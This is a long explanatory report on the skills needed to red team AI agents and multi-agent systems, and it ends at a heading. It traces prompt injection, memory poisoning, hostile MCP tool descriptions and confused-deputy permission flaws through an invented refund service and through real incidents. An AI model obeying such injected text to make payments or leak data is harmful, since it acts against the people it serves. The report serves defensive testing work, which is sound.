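# The skills needed to red team AI agents and multi-agent systems

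## What changes for a red team when the AI system can act?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with its owner's permission. The attackers are called the red team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the formal use of the term to the 1960s, when the US military modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour as the red side and its own as the blue. Computer security later adopted the term. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* in its glossary of security terms as an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

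Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming, and the line between the two is blurry. NIST's *penetration testing* entry lists seven definitions, and in most of them testers try to get around a system's security features. A red team starts from the adversary and what that adversary wants. At a shop that pays refunds online, a penetration tester might look for a way past the login on the payment server. A red team playing a dishonest customer would look for any way to get money the customer is not owed, including ways that leave every security feature working as designed.

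Red teaming also differs from running a fixed benchmark, which is a set of attacks written in advance, run in the same form against every system and scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal. A benchmark is easy to run and repeat, but real attackers notice what fails and try something else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes work on Google's Gemini models, treats such tests as only a useful baseline, because an attacker who knows the defence will optimise against it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A benchmark's built-in attacks rarely succeeded against the defences that did best on it, but attacks adapted to those defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. The gap may well be narrower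 on a larger model, but this result is enough to make a good benchmark score weak evidence of safety.

Red teaming has never had a settled meaning in AI. A 2023 US executive order defined it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. Feffer and colleagues thought this strikingly vague, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still reported a lack of consensus on scope, structure and criteria. Feffer and colleagues also examined six public exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and found that broad goals like uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Some testers, short of time, kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce. One exercise resulted in a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026)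 contrasts this sort of ad-hoc prompt testing with red teaming in computer security, where teams emulate a particular adversary through several stages and report in a standard form. Ad-hoc testing can still find many problems in a chatbot, but it is much less useful for a system that can act.

### One agent and its loop

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like query a database, send an email or make a payment. *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes agents in much the same way.

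Suppose a customer asks a single agent where a parcel is. The loop starts with reading. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, combines the developer's instructions, the customer's message and everything that has happened so far into one long text, the context, and feeds it to the model. The model then plans by writing text about what to do next, in this case looking up the order. To call a tool, the model writes a function's name and inputs, here an order number, and the harness executes the call, so the model never accesses the database directly. The harness adds the result to the context, and some agents also save notes in a memory that outlasts the task. The loop repeats with the longer context until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

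A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the harness clears the working context, but anything in long-term memory stays.

Nobody fixes the order of these steps beforehand, which is how Anthropic's guide distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows. In a workflow, the programmer writes the path and the model fills in parts of it, so a tester can read the possible paths from the code. An agent's model picks the path while running, so the tester has to run the agent to find out which paths it takes.

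### Several agents and a refund service

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass tasks, messages or data to one another. Many such systems have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent plans the research, saves the plan to memory in case its context grows too long and loses the beginning, and then creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context. The lead agent writes the assignments in ordinary prose, which each subagent has to interpret. In one case that involved no attacker, the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, and one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

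The example from here on is an invented retailer that uses four agents to handle refunds. This is an ordinary job for such systems, and Anthropic's guide for developers mentions refunds among the actions that customer-support systems can handle. A reception agent reads and answers customers' emails. An orders agent queries the order database. A supervisor, which is also the orchestrator, approves or refuses refunds, and a payment agent pays them. All four can read and write a shared memory, which holds notes about customers and past refunds and persists between sessions.

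The retailer refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, never pays more than the item's price, and allows each customer at most $300 in refunds a month. These rules are written as plain sentences in the supervisor's instructions, but the payment tool checks only that the order number exists.

A customer writes that a kettle, order 4417, arrived cracked, and asks for the money back.

| Step | Agent | What it reads | What it does |
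|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reception | The customer's email | Summarises the request, saves the summary in the shared memory and sends it to the supervisor |
| 2 | Supervisor | The summary | Asks the orders agent for the record of order 4417 |
| 3 | Orders | The supervisor's request | Queries the database and reports: one kettle, $40, delivered six days ago, no refund so far |
| 4 | Supervisor | The report, the refund rules and the notes on this customer | Approves $40 and assigns the payment |
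| 5 | Payment | The approval | Calls the payment tool with the order number and the amount, then saves a note of the payment |
| 6 | Reception | The note of the payment | Emails the customer that $40 is on its way |

Everything went well, although no agent saw the whole task. The payment agent never read the email, and the reception agent never saw the order record. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as usual when an orchestrator delegates work. The specialised agents generally can't see the full task, so the orchestrator's mistakes affect everything downstream. The paper also warns that a system may not be safe even if each of its agents is. It mainly covers unreliability within one organisation, without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit the same gaps, and testing the four agents one at a time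 would miss them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes an early demonstration by Riley Goodside, who asked GPT-3, then a leading language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and write something else, and GPT-3 followed it.

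A prompt injection is direct when the attacker enters the hostile text through the ordinary user interface, and indirect when the text is in data that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect injection and demonstrated it on purpose-built applications and real ones, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. David C gives an everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

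The same post explains why the problem persists. Older attacks on databases also disguised commands as data, and programmers largely ended them by making the database keep the two apart. A language model has no such separation, because its instructions and data form one text from which it predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and advises designers to limit what a successful injection can do. A red team can apply this advice by assuming that some hostile text will get through and testing how far its effects spread.

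In the refund service, a single email can be both kinds of injection. A dishonest customer who emails hostile text to the reception agent is attacking that agent directly. But the reception agent summarises the email for the supervisor, and if the hostile text survives the summary, it reaches the supervisor in what looks like an ordinary internal message. A tester who tries prompts only on the reception agent and finds its replies harmless has not tested whether an attack can reach the supervisor this way.

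### Actions, absent attackers and traces

A chatbot that has been prompt-injected produces bad text, but someone still has to read it and act on it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that in an agent, injected text can affect which tool the model selects, the values it supplies and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. Even if the customer's email is polite, the retailer's system could make a payment it should have refused, pay $400 instead of $40, or have its supervisor mistake an old refund for a new claim.

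*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a vulnerability in a real product, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Content that an attacker had placed in a project's files caused the agent to run arbitrary commands on the computer during routine work. The survey also reports attack success rates of 50–80% against coding agents, but the Copilot case is better evidence because those figures are second-hand and will soon be out of date. The goals in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, are also actions: sending a summary of someone's email to an outsider, or transferring cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet.

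The harm an injection can do depends on the tools the agent can use. David C's rule is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Before it starts, the red team has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests leaked data, unauthorised tool use and policy bypass as criteria, but not offensive language.

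The attacker may also never communicate with the agent directly. The survey notes that indirect injection requires only the ability to place content where the agent will look, not access to the channel between user and agent. LivePI lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, responses from other software, code repositories and executable programs among the possible places. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) stresses that the agent has an otherwise legitimate reason to read the hostile content. An honest user can set off the attack by asking for help, and *AgentSys* (2026) adds that one attacker can reach many agents by seeding many pages. Suppose the retailer's couriers can type delivery notes into the order database. A courier can then plant text for the orders agent to read without ever contacting the refund service, and a customer who reports a cracked kettle will trigger the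 attack. The tester's list of possible attackers has to include everyone who can write to anything the four agents read.

Finally, the tester now examines a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results, instead of a reply. In a multi-agent system the trace has to cover all the agents, as the table above does on a small scale. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The last email in the kettle case would show $40 whether the payment agent had sent $40, $400 or nothing. A tester therefore needs the trace to see how a result came about and the payment ledger to see what the result was. OpenAI's tutorial on evaluating such systems centers on many recorded runs,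 which engineers search for recurring patterns before deciding where a person should look.

A single run proves little, because two runs from the same starting point can take different paths. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. A tester who tries an attack once and sees it fail will probably dismiss it. But if the attack works in one run out of twenty, and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

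Red teamers still need to be good at wording prompts, but that mostly helps them get hostile text past one model. Published lists divide the other skills in various ways; testing the refund service takes four. Testers need to know the system's architecture, including which agent reads what, which tools each agent can use, and where one agent can pass on a customer's words as an instruction to another. They need to understand distributed systems, in which separate programs coordinate by sending messages, to test what happens when two agents handle the same refund at once or a confirmation goes missing. They also need to understand attacks that unfold over time, because the shared memory carries text from one session to the next and hostile content saved today (memory poisoning) may take effect weeks later. Finally, they need business judgement to spot losses in traces where every agent followed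 the rules, such as when a customer reports breakages worth exactly $300 every month.

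## Which skills are named as necessary, by whom, and on what evidence?

Testing the refund service takes four skills: architecture, distributed systems, attacks over time and business judgement. These closely match a list published in February 2026 by Adversa AI, a company that sells security testing for AI. Microsoft's red team, an industry association, researchers, employers and European regulators have also published requirements. They agree on much, but none offers evidence comparing teams that have these skills with teams that lack them. Most of the evidence is professional experience or argument, and the most precise-looking numbers have no visible basis.

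### Adversa AI's two lists

Adversa AI's *Why chatbot red teaming won't save you from agentic AI disasters* lists four kinds of expertise besides writing prompts. Architectural expertise means understanding how orchestration, memory, tools and the messages between agents affect one another. Temporal testing capability means being able to design attacks that unfold over days, weeks or months. Multi-agent analysis means finding ways to turn connected agents against each other through the trust, messages and resources they share. Business logic integration means recognising behaviour that is technically correct but disastrous for the business. The company thinks typical security researchers lack the domain knowledge for this last skill.

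The post illustrates this with a hypothetical company whose testers had tried thousands of prompt injections and reported a 97% block rate. An attacker then sends the company's email assistant an ordinary-looking enquiry containing a false rule about copying certain correspondence to an outside address. The assistant saves the rule in its memory and follows it for six weeks. This is a good example of what testers miss when they look at one session at a time, since nothing harmful happens on the day the email arrives. Adversa AI never explains the $4.2 million figure in the heading above the example.

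The same post estimates that prompt creativity is about 20% of what agent testing needs, but it is unclear whether that is a share of hours worked, weaknesses found, losses prevented or something else. The post assigns the other 80% to systems security, distributed systems and architectural analysis, which leaves out the business knowledge it called for a few lines earlier. It also estimates that current prompt injection testing covers about 15% of an agent's attack surface (all the points at which an attacker could act on it). The post gives no method for either estimate.

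Eight weeks later the company published a different list. Adversa AI’s *You’re simulating the wrong attacker* (2026) names five domains:

- prompt and social engineering
- application security, which covers things like logins, data flows and the inputs that tools accept
- architecture and distributed systems
- data and machine-learning security, such as poisoned training data or images altered to fool a model
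- business logic and domain expertise

Multi-agent analysis is now part of the third domain. Testing over time is no longer on the list, although the post still recommends at least one attack campaign lasting several weeks. These changes are minor, but they suggest that the divisions are a convenient way to sort the work and shouldn't be used as a basis for calculations.

Unfortunately, the second post estimates numerically how much of the "actual threat surface" each type of team can test. The first three columns below are Adversa AI's, and the last is a count of domains, with half a point for a partial one.

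| Type of team | Domains it covers | Claimed coverage | Domains divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot red team | Prompts | About 20% | 20% |
| Traditional application security | Application security, some social engineering | About 30% | 30% |
| Top specialist security firm | Application security, architecture, some prompts | About 50% | 50% |
| Full agent red team | All five | Over 90% | 100% |

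The percentages match this count so closely that they may simply come from it, though Adversa AI doesn't say. If so, they rest on the assumption that each domain accounts for a fifth of the weaknesses in every system, which can't be right. For example, someone who knows how customers cheat on refunds might find most of the important weaknesses in a refund service that reads only text, where an expert in altered images would find none.

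The company also has an interest in these numbers, since both posts promote its own platform for red teaming agents, and the second claims that perhaps a dozen firms in the world can credibly offer the full service. The percentages shouldn't influence anyone's hiring or budget. The list of skills could still be right, and the post's six imagined attackers support it, especially the patient insider, who makes small, authorised and unremarkable changes over several weeks. A tester who only writes prompts would never play that role.

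### What Microsoft's red team learned

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is based on much more evidence. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products. The paper draws eight lessons from that work, several of which are in effect about what testers need to know.

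One skill is working backwards from a possible harm to the ways an adversary could cause it. In the refund service, a tester would begin with money going to someone who isn't owed it, then look for every way a request can reach the payment tool. This takes knowledge of the whole system. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompt injections to discover the names of internal functions, used an indirect injection to get a script that ran those functions, then executed the script to extract private data. They wrote the injections by hand, so skill with prompts clearly mattered, but the prompts would have achieved little if nobody on the team had understood the software around the model.

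Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft disagree with Adversa AI about machine-learning expertise. The dispute concerns gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker calculates how small changes to an input would alter the model's output and uses the results to construct a hostile input. Adversa AI includes these attacks in its fourth domain, the one where it thinks most teams have critical gaps. The Microsoft team found that basic techniques often work just as well and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks also take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give.

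Microsoft's paper supports this with a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. Their creators had used simple tricks, such as cropping or masking images and stretching logos. If a team can hire one more specialist, Microsoft's evidence favours someone who knows the surrounding system over someone who can compute gradients. The choice would be harder for a product built on an open-weight model, because attackers can download a copy and study it for as long as they like.

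Microsoft's team also relied on people from outside security. A language model can judge whether an output contains hate speech, but the team found such judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, and it brought in subject experts for several operations. It is drawing up guidelines with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine for testing chatbots that talk to people in distress. It also wants testers from diverse cultural backgrounds, because what counts as harm can differ between countries. When it tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, safety behaviour carried over from English surprisingly well, but the paper leaves open whether this holds for languages with less training text.

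This is good evidence that red teams need to understand systems and include people who know the field where a product will operate. There is much less evidence for the other skills. The five case studies cover an image-based attack on a model's safeguards, an automated telephone scam, a distressed chatbot user, gender bias in generated pictures and a flaw in a video-processing application. None involves several agents or an attack stored in memory that takes effect later. The paper also doesn't record which expertise led to which discovery, so a reader can't tell how much a team would lose by leaving any of it out.

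### A testing guide and an argument from systems theory

Two other documents from 2025 give more attention to agents. One is the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It covers permission escalation, orchestration flaws, memory manipulation and supply-chain risks, among other things. The alliance recommends the guide to penetration testers, agent developers, security architects and AI safety professionals, and wants teams to test whole workflows and the dependencies between agents as well as single models.

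Adversa AI's *CSA's Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) summarises ten test areas from the CSA guide. It also says that the company helped write the guide, so the guide is not independent confirmation of Adversa AI's list. The skills have to be inferred from the tests. Poisoned knowledge bases and manipulated context call for someone who can follow hostile content across sessions. Exploitation of trust between agents and the spread of damage from one compromised agent call for someone who understands how the agents connect. The ten areas call for little business judgement. None covers an agent that keeps to its rules while the company loses money, like the supervisor that approves $300 of doubtful breakages every month.

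*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* draws on systems theory, which studies how the parts of a system together produce behaviour that none of them produces alone. Each agent's loop feeds into larger loops with its users, other agents and the surroundings it acts on. The paper recommends mapping these interactions and looking for weaknesses that appear only when agents coordinate. In the refund service, that would mean examining what happens when the supervisor approves a refund because of a note another agent wrote after an earlier approval. Each agent may handle its own step correctly while the notes make a bad decision look more and more routine.

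The paper concludes that a red team needs several professions. Technical staff are best placed to probe the model, policy experts to find conflicts with regulation, ethicists to question the values built into the system, and domain specialists to judge what would happen in practice. Their work should start before anyone builds the system, with questions such as what it must never be allowed to do, and continue after release, when its behaviour may drift. This position is sensible, and the retailer would benefit from including someone from its fraud department. But the paper offers no measurements to support it. It doesn't show that a mixed team finds more than a purely technical one, or when adding another specialist stops being worth the cost.

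### What red teamers report about their own work

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. They found participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. More than half of the 17 had under a year's experience of red teaming, and only two were women.

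The study was about harmful content, so it offers limited evidence about agents. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing because their work concerned faulty products, not harm to users. Those two might have been the most relevant interviewees for testing something like the refund service, where the main risk is a loss to the business.

The interviews show that skilled testers can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding requires expensive changes. One contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win. Another participant's team got into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop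 its attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side.

The interviews also complicate the case for domain expertise, which is on the usual lists of skills. Psychologists who advised on an AI therapy product could suggest improvements, but they didn't know how generative AI works, and questionnaires that were fine in a clinic confused or annoyed users when the AI administered them. So adding a retail expert to a technical team for an afternoon probably isn't enough. The expert has to learn what agents do differently, and the testers have to learn enough about refunds to ask the right questions.

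The second is architectural knowledge. One participant thought that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. This is one person's observation about models, but a tester who helped design the four refund agents might have the same problem if they still trust the supervisor's instructions to hold. A team may want one member who knows the system well and another who doesn't.

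Ren and colleagues had 17 participants in one country, so they can't establish how common any of these experiences are. But they are the only researchers here who systematically asked red teamers about their work, and they make a good case that every list should also include the standing to report an unwelcome result and have someone act on it.

### What employers ask for and what courses teach

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies including Microsoft, Google and IBM. It analyses job postings in the G7 countries from April 2024 to March 2026, using data from the recruitment companies Cornerstone and Indeed. In the last six months of that period, 28.5% of cybersecurity postings listed AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier.

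The consortium also looked more closely at cybersecurity postings that mention agents. These are the shares that asked for each skill:

| Skill | Share of agent-related postings |
|---|---|
| Automation in the Python programming language | 55% |
| Prompt and context engineering | 46% |
| Security of AI models | 42% |
| Agent orchestration | 38% |
| Running machine-learning systems in production | 34% |
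| Databases and pipelines that retrieve text for a model | 29% |
| AI red teaming | 27% |
| Model governance and evaluation | 24% |

Employers want people who understand how agents fit together, and they want prompt skills even more often. The 46% has little to do with Adversa AI's 20%, because most of these postings are not for red teamers, and people who build or supervise agents also need to write prompts. Attacks over time and business logic don't appear in the table. Employers may not value these skills, or the skills may have no standard name that would show up in an advertisement.

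A count of advertisements measures demand, not whether the people hired with these skills find more weaknesses, and employers may well copy one another's wording. The same caution applies to a survey in the report, in which Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders what they had most trouble finding in entry-level candidates. Hands-on experience with agents came first at 49%, followed by technical depth in cybersecurity at 48% and human skills such as communication at 45%. Cisco treats these as a cluster because the gaps are small. The consortium's members also run large training programmes, so they have some interest in a skills shortage.

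Two of the training schemes in the report illustrate how training providers are responding to demand for these skills. Cisco's Networking Academy runs a capture-the-flag competition, in which students solve realistic security problems to find hidden markers. They practise ethical hacking and work with networking technology, which is a useful start on learning architecture. The DC Tech Hub, in Washington, offers a paid 12-month apprenticeship, with 15 weeks of technical training and nine months on client projects at the consulting firm Accenture. The client work might teach some business judgement, depending on the project.

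Neither description mentions poisoned memory, delayed attacks or failures between agents. A graduate of either scheme would probably spot that the retailer's payment tool checks only whether an order number exists, but would be less prepared for a false customer note that has no effect until the next claim. The consortium presents the schemes as illustrations and hasn't evaluated them, so there is no evidence yet of how well their graduates perform.

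### Formal qualifications

Regulators have a stronger reason than employers to specify who is qualified, but the European rules on AI are rather general. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

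According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, appendices 3.4 and 3.5 require developers who sign the Code to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Exceptions apply if a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or if the developer cannot find an evaluator after a reasonable search. Evaluators need relevant academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict security rules. The developer gives them suitable access, for example to the model's internal activations or to a version with few safeguards.

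That summary omits orchestration, memory and business processes, which makes sense for rules about models. But the Code therefore offers little help to a company that buys a model and builds agents around it. The evaluators might test the model inside the refund service very well without learning that a payment tool exists.

Europe's financial rules are more demanding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers work on live systems and imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm, based on current threat intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed requirements. Firms have to choose providers with the skills for red teaming, "and not only penetration tests", because the test covers a firm's people and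 processes as well as its technology. The regulation also calls for suitable experience in the financial industry.

Springlex (2025), an online copy of the regulation, lists some of the criteria. External testers must provide at least five references from earlier penetration testing and red-team assignments. The separate team that gathers intelligence about likely attackers must include a manager with at least five years' experience in that field. If a firm can show that no qualified provider is available, it may use others, provided that it deals with the added risk and the supervising authority assesses the criteria.

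The regulation also covers how long testing should last, which the job data and the AI Code (at least in summary) leave out. The European Commission requires at least 12 weeks for the active phase, based on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier European testing framework. A team with 12 weeks can plant something and wait, which is impossible in a test that lasts an afternoon. These rules are about financial firms in general, though, and wouldn't apply to the retailer. Five references from conventional networks also don't prove that someone can trace an injection through four agents.

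### Are these just ordinary security skills?

Agent testing arguably needs no new profession. Security testers have always had to understand architecture, and they looked for stolen privileges, unsafe inputs and badly timed requests long before language-model agents existed. Even Adversa AI, which calls agent red teaming a fundamentally different discipline, describes most of the work as systems security, distributed systems and architectural analysis applied to something new.

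Microsoft's experience is the best evidence for this view. The video-processing application used an outdated component called FFmpeg. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders couldn't reach. Security testers know this type of flaw well, and it didn't involve the AI model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a weakness in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of the pieces they were sent in. The fix was to transmit the data more securely. A team of prompt specialists could easily have missed both flaws.

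*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which similarly regards AI red teaming as one part of testing and evaluating AI, which should build on established methods for testing software. But the paper acknowledges that cybersecurity skills may not transfer as well as its own recommendations assume, because AI systems behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting.

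The refund service has weaknesses of both kinds. A payment tool that checks only the order number is a familiar design error, and a competent application tester would find it without writing any prompts. The tester has to try many wordings, and repeat each one, to find out whether a customer's hostile sentence survives the reception agent's summary. Someone used to conventional software, where the same input usually gives the same result, might stop after the first failed attempt.

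The sceptics are probably right about most of the skills but too optimistic about how ready people with those skills are to red team agents. If the retailer had to choose, an experienced application tester who spends some weeks learning how agents work looks like a safer choice than a talented prompt writer with no security background. That judgement is based on Microsoft's cases, though, and one good experiment could overturn it. Researchers would give teams with different backgrounds the same multi-agent system and equal time, then compare the confirmed weaknesses each team found.

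Until someone does that, the support for each skill looks like this:

| Skill | Who names it | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of agents, tools and memory | Adversa AI, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Cloud Security Alliance, employers | Experience from over 80 operations, mostly on simpler systems; demand in job advertisements |
| Distributed systems and interaction between agents | Adversa AI, Cloud Security Alliance, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* | A vendor's opinion, a guide the vendor helped to write, and theory |
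| Attacks that unfold over time | Adversa AI, Cloud Security Alliance | An invented example and guidance; the 12-week minimum in EU financial rules is indirect support |
| Business and domain judgement | Adversa AI, Bullwinkel and colleagues, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, European Commission | Professional experience, mainly with harmful content; a legal requirement in finance |
| Conventional application security | Adversa AI, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Documented flaws in real AI products |
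| Gradient-based and similar attacks on models | Adversa AI | A vendor's opinion; Microsoft's experience suggests a lower priority |
| Writing adversarial prompts | Adversa AI, Bullwinkel and colleagues, employers | Successful attacks in real operations; demand for prompt skills in general |
| Standing to report unwelcome findings | Ren and colleagues | 17 interviews in one country |

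## What must testers know about how an agent is built and connected?

Architecture is the best supported of the skills specific to agents, but "understands architecture" is a vague job requirement. In practice it means being able to work out which outside text can influence which action. A tester can do this in five steps:

1. List every source of data that an outsider can write to.
2. List every tool and the identity it runs under, meaning whose account it uses and what that account permits.
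3. Draw the trust boundaries, the points where data or a request passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.
4. Trace which sources can influence which consequential actions.
5. Test those paths.

The method comes from ordinary software security, where source-sink analysis follows untrusted input through a program to the places where it could do damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies it to agents. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Lecture slides from UT Austin use the same framing and add that the source may be accidental, such as an out-of-date file, so the map is useful even when nobody is attacking.

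OpenAI thinks filters that try to recognise hostile text usually miss well-developed attacks, which now look more like a con artist's message than a crude command, so spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as routine correspondence about staff records and worked 50% of the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI therefore advises designers, as David C does, to limit what a successful attack can do rather than concentrate on filters. A tester has to know where those limits are to check them.

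### What the agents read

The refund service has at least three untrusted sources. Customers write the emails, and couriers write the delivery notes in the order database. The third source, the description of the email tool, is easier to miss.

The harness puts a short description of each tool into the model's context, giving the tool's name, purpose and inputs, so that the model can use it. The model reads these descriptions with the rest of its context, so a description can act as an instruction. Programmers who build a tool themselves also write its description. But many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The supplier of the tools runs a program called an MCP server, which provides both the tools and their descriptions.

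Suppose the retailer rents its email tool from a small supplier in this way. The supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems, could then change text that the reception agent reads while handling every claim, without changing the retailer's own code.

Security teams already check a product's software supply chain, meaning all the outside components it depends on, for malicious code. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published by Microsoft's AI red team in June 2026, points out that a compromised component can now change an agent's behaviour using plain language, without any malicious code. It recommends keeping an inventory that includes prompt templates and tool descriptions, verifying where each component came from, and fixing its version so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

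Microsoft also reports that CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. It reports 336 malicious add-ons in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. Some of the add-ons posed as trading bots and stole login details. These figures are good evidence that attackers target the supply chain, but they don't separate hostile descriptions, the newer kind of attack, from ordinary malicious code, so it's hard to say how common hostile descriptions are.

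### What the tools can do, and for whom

The refund service has four tools: an order lookup, the payment tool, the email tool and a tool for writing to the shared memory. The tester needs to know more than each tool's purpose.

| Tool | Agent that uses it | Identity it runs under | What that identity permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Orders | The retailer's database account | Reading any customer's order |
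| Payment | Payment | The retailer's account with its bank | Refunding any order, in any amount |
| Email | Reception | The customer-service mailbox | Replying to whoever wrote in |
| Writing to memory | All four | One shared account | Adding or changing notes on any customer |

The principle of least privilege, that each component should have only the permissions its job requires, applies to the last column. The payment agent never needs to refund more than the price of an item, but its account can refund any amount, and the only safeguard against a larger refund is the text of the supervisor's instructions.

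Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows how such a gap can be exploited. Tenable, a security company, built a travel-booking agent and filled its records with invented customers. The agent needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates or number of guests. The same permission covered the price field, and the testers got the agent to cut a trip from $1,000 to $0. They had also given it a tool that fetched one booking at a time, expecting this to keep customers' records separate, but the agent used the tool several times and returned other customers' card details.

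Tenable designed this agent itself and sells a product for securing such agents, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how common the fault is in real ones. It is still a good reason to check permissions field by field, because permission to edit bookings can sound reasonable without specifying which parts of a booking the agent can change.

A tool's effects can also extend beyond the tool. Willison (2026) discussed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. The message went only to the user, but it could include images from outside websites. Opening it made the user's email program contact those sites, and these requests could pass data to an attacker. A tester who recorded only that the agent "can email the user" would have missed this.

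The identity column matters because none of the four tools runs under the customer's identity. Each uses the retailer's authority on the customer's behalf, which makes a confused deputy possible, meaning a component induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers this problem among the attacks on MCP systems. Corgea's *Securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers* explains that the usual cause is a server acting with its own broad privileges instead of those of the person asking, which lets that person reach data and actions that should be off limits.

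The defence starts with authentication, which means establishing who is making a request. Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram shows what can happen without it. Meta released the assistant in March 2026 with the power to resolve account problems (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). Krebs on Security (2026) reported, after the Obama White House's old account was defaced, that attackers had found the assistant would attach a new email address to someone else's account during a password reset. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password*, citing Meta's notice to the attorney general of Maine, reports that 20,225 accounts were compromised between 17 April and 31 May.

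Willison (2026) thought this hardly counted as prompt injection, because the attackers had more or less just asked. The assistant had authority over accounts and used it for people who hadn't shown that they owned them. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that the attackers could request resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but couldn't take those accounts over. Two-factor authentication was a check outside the chatbot, and it still worked when the chatbot failed. A tester with no talent for writing prompts could have predicted most of this by asking what the assistant could change and how it verified who was asking.

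### Twelve pairs

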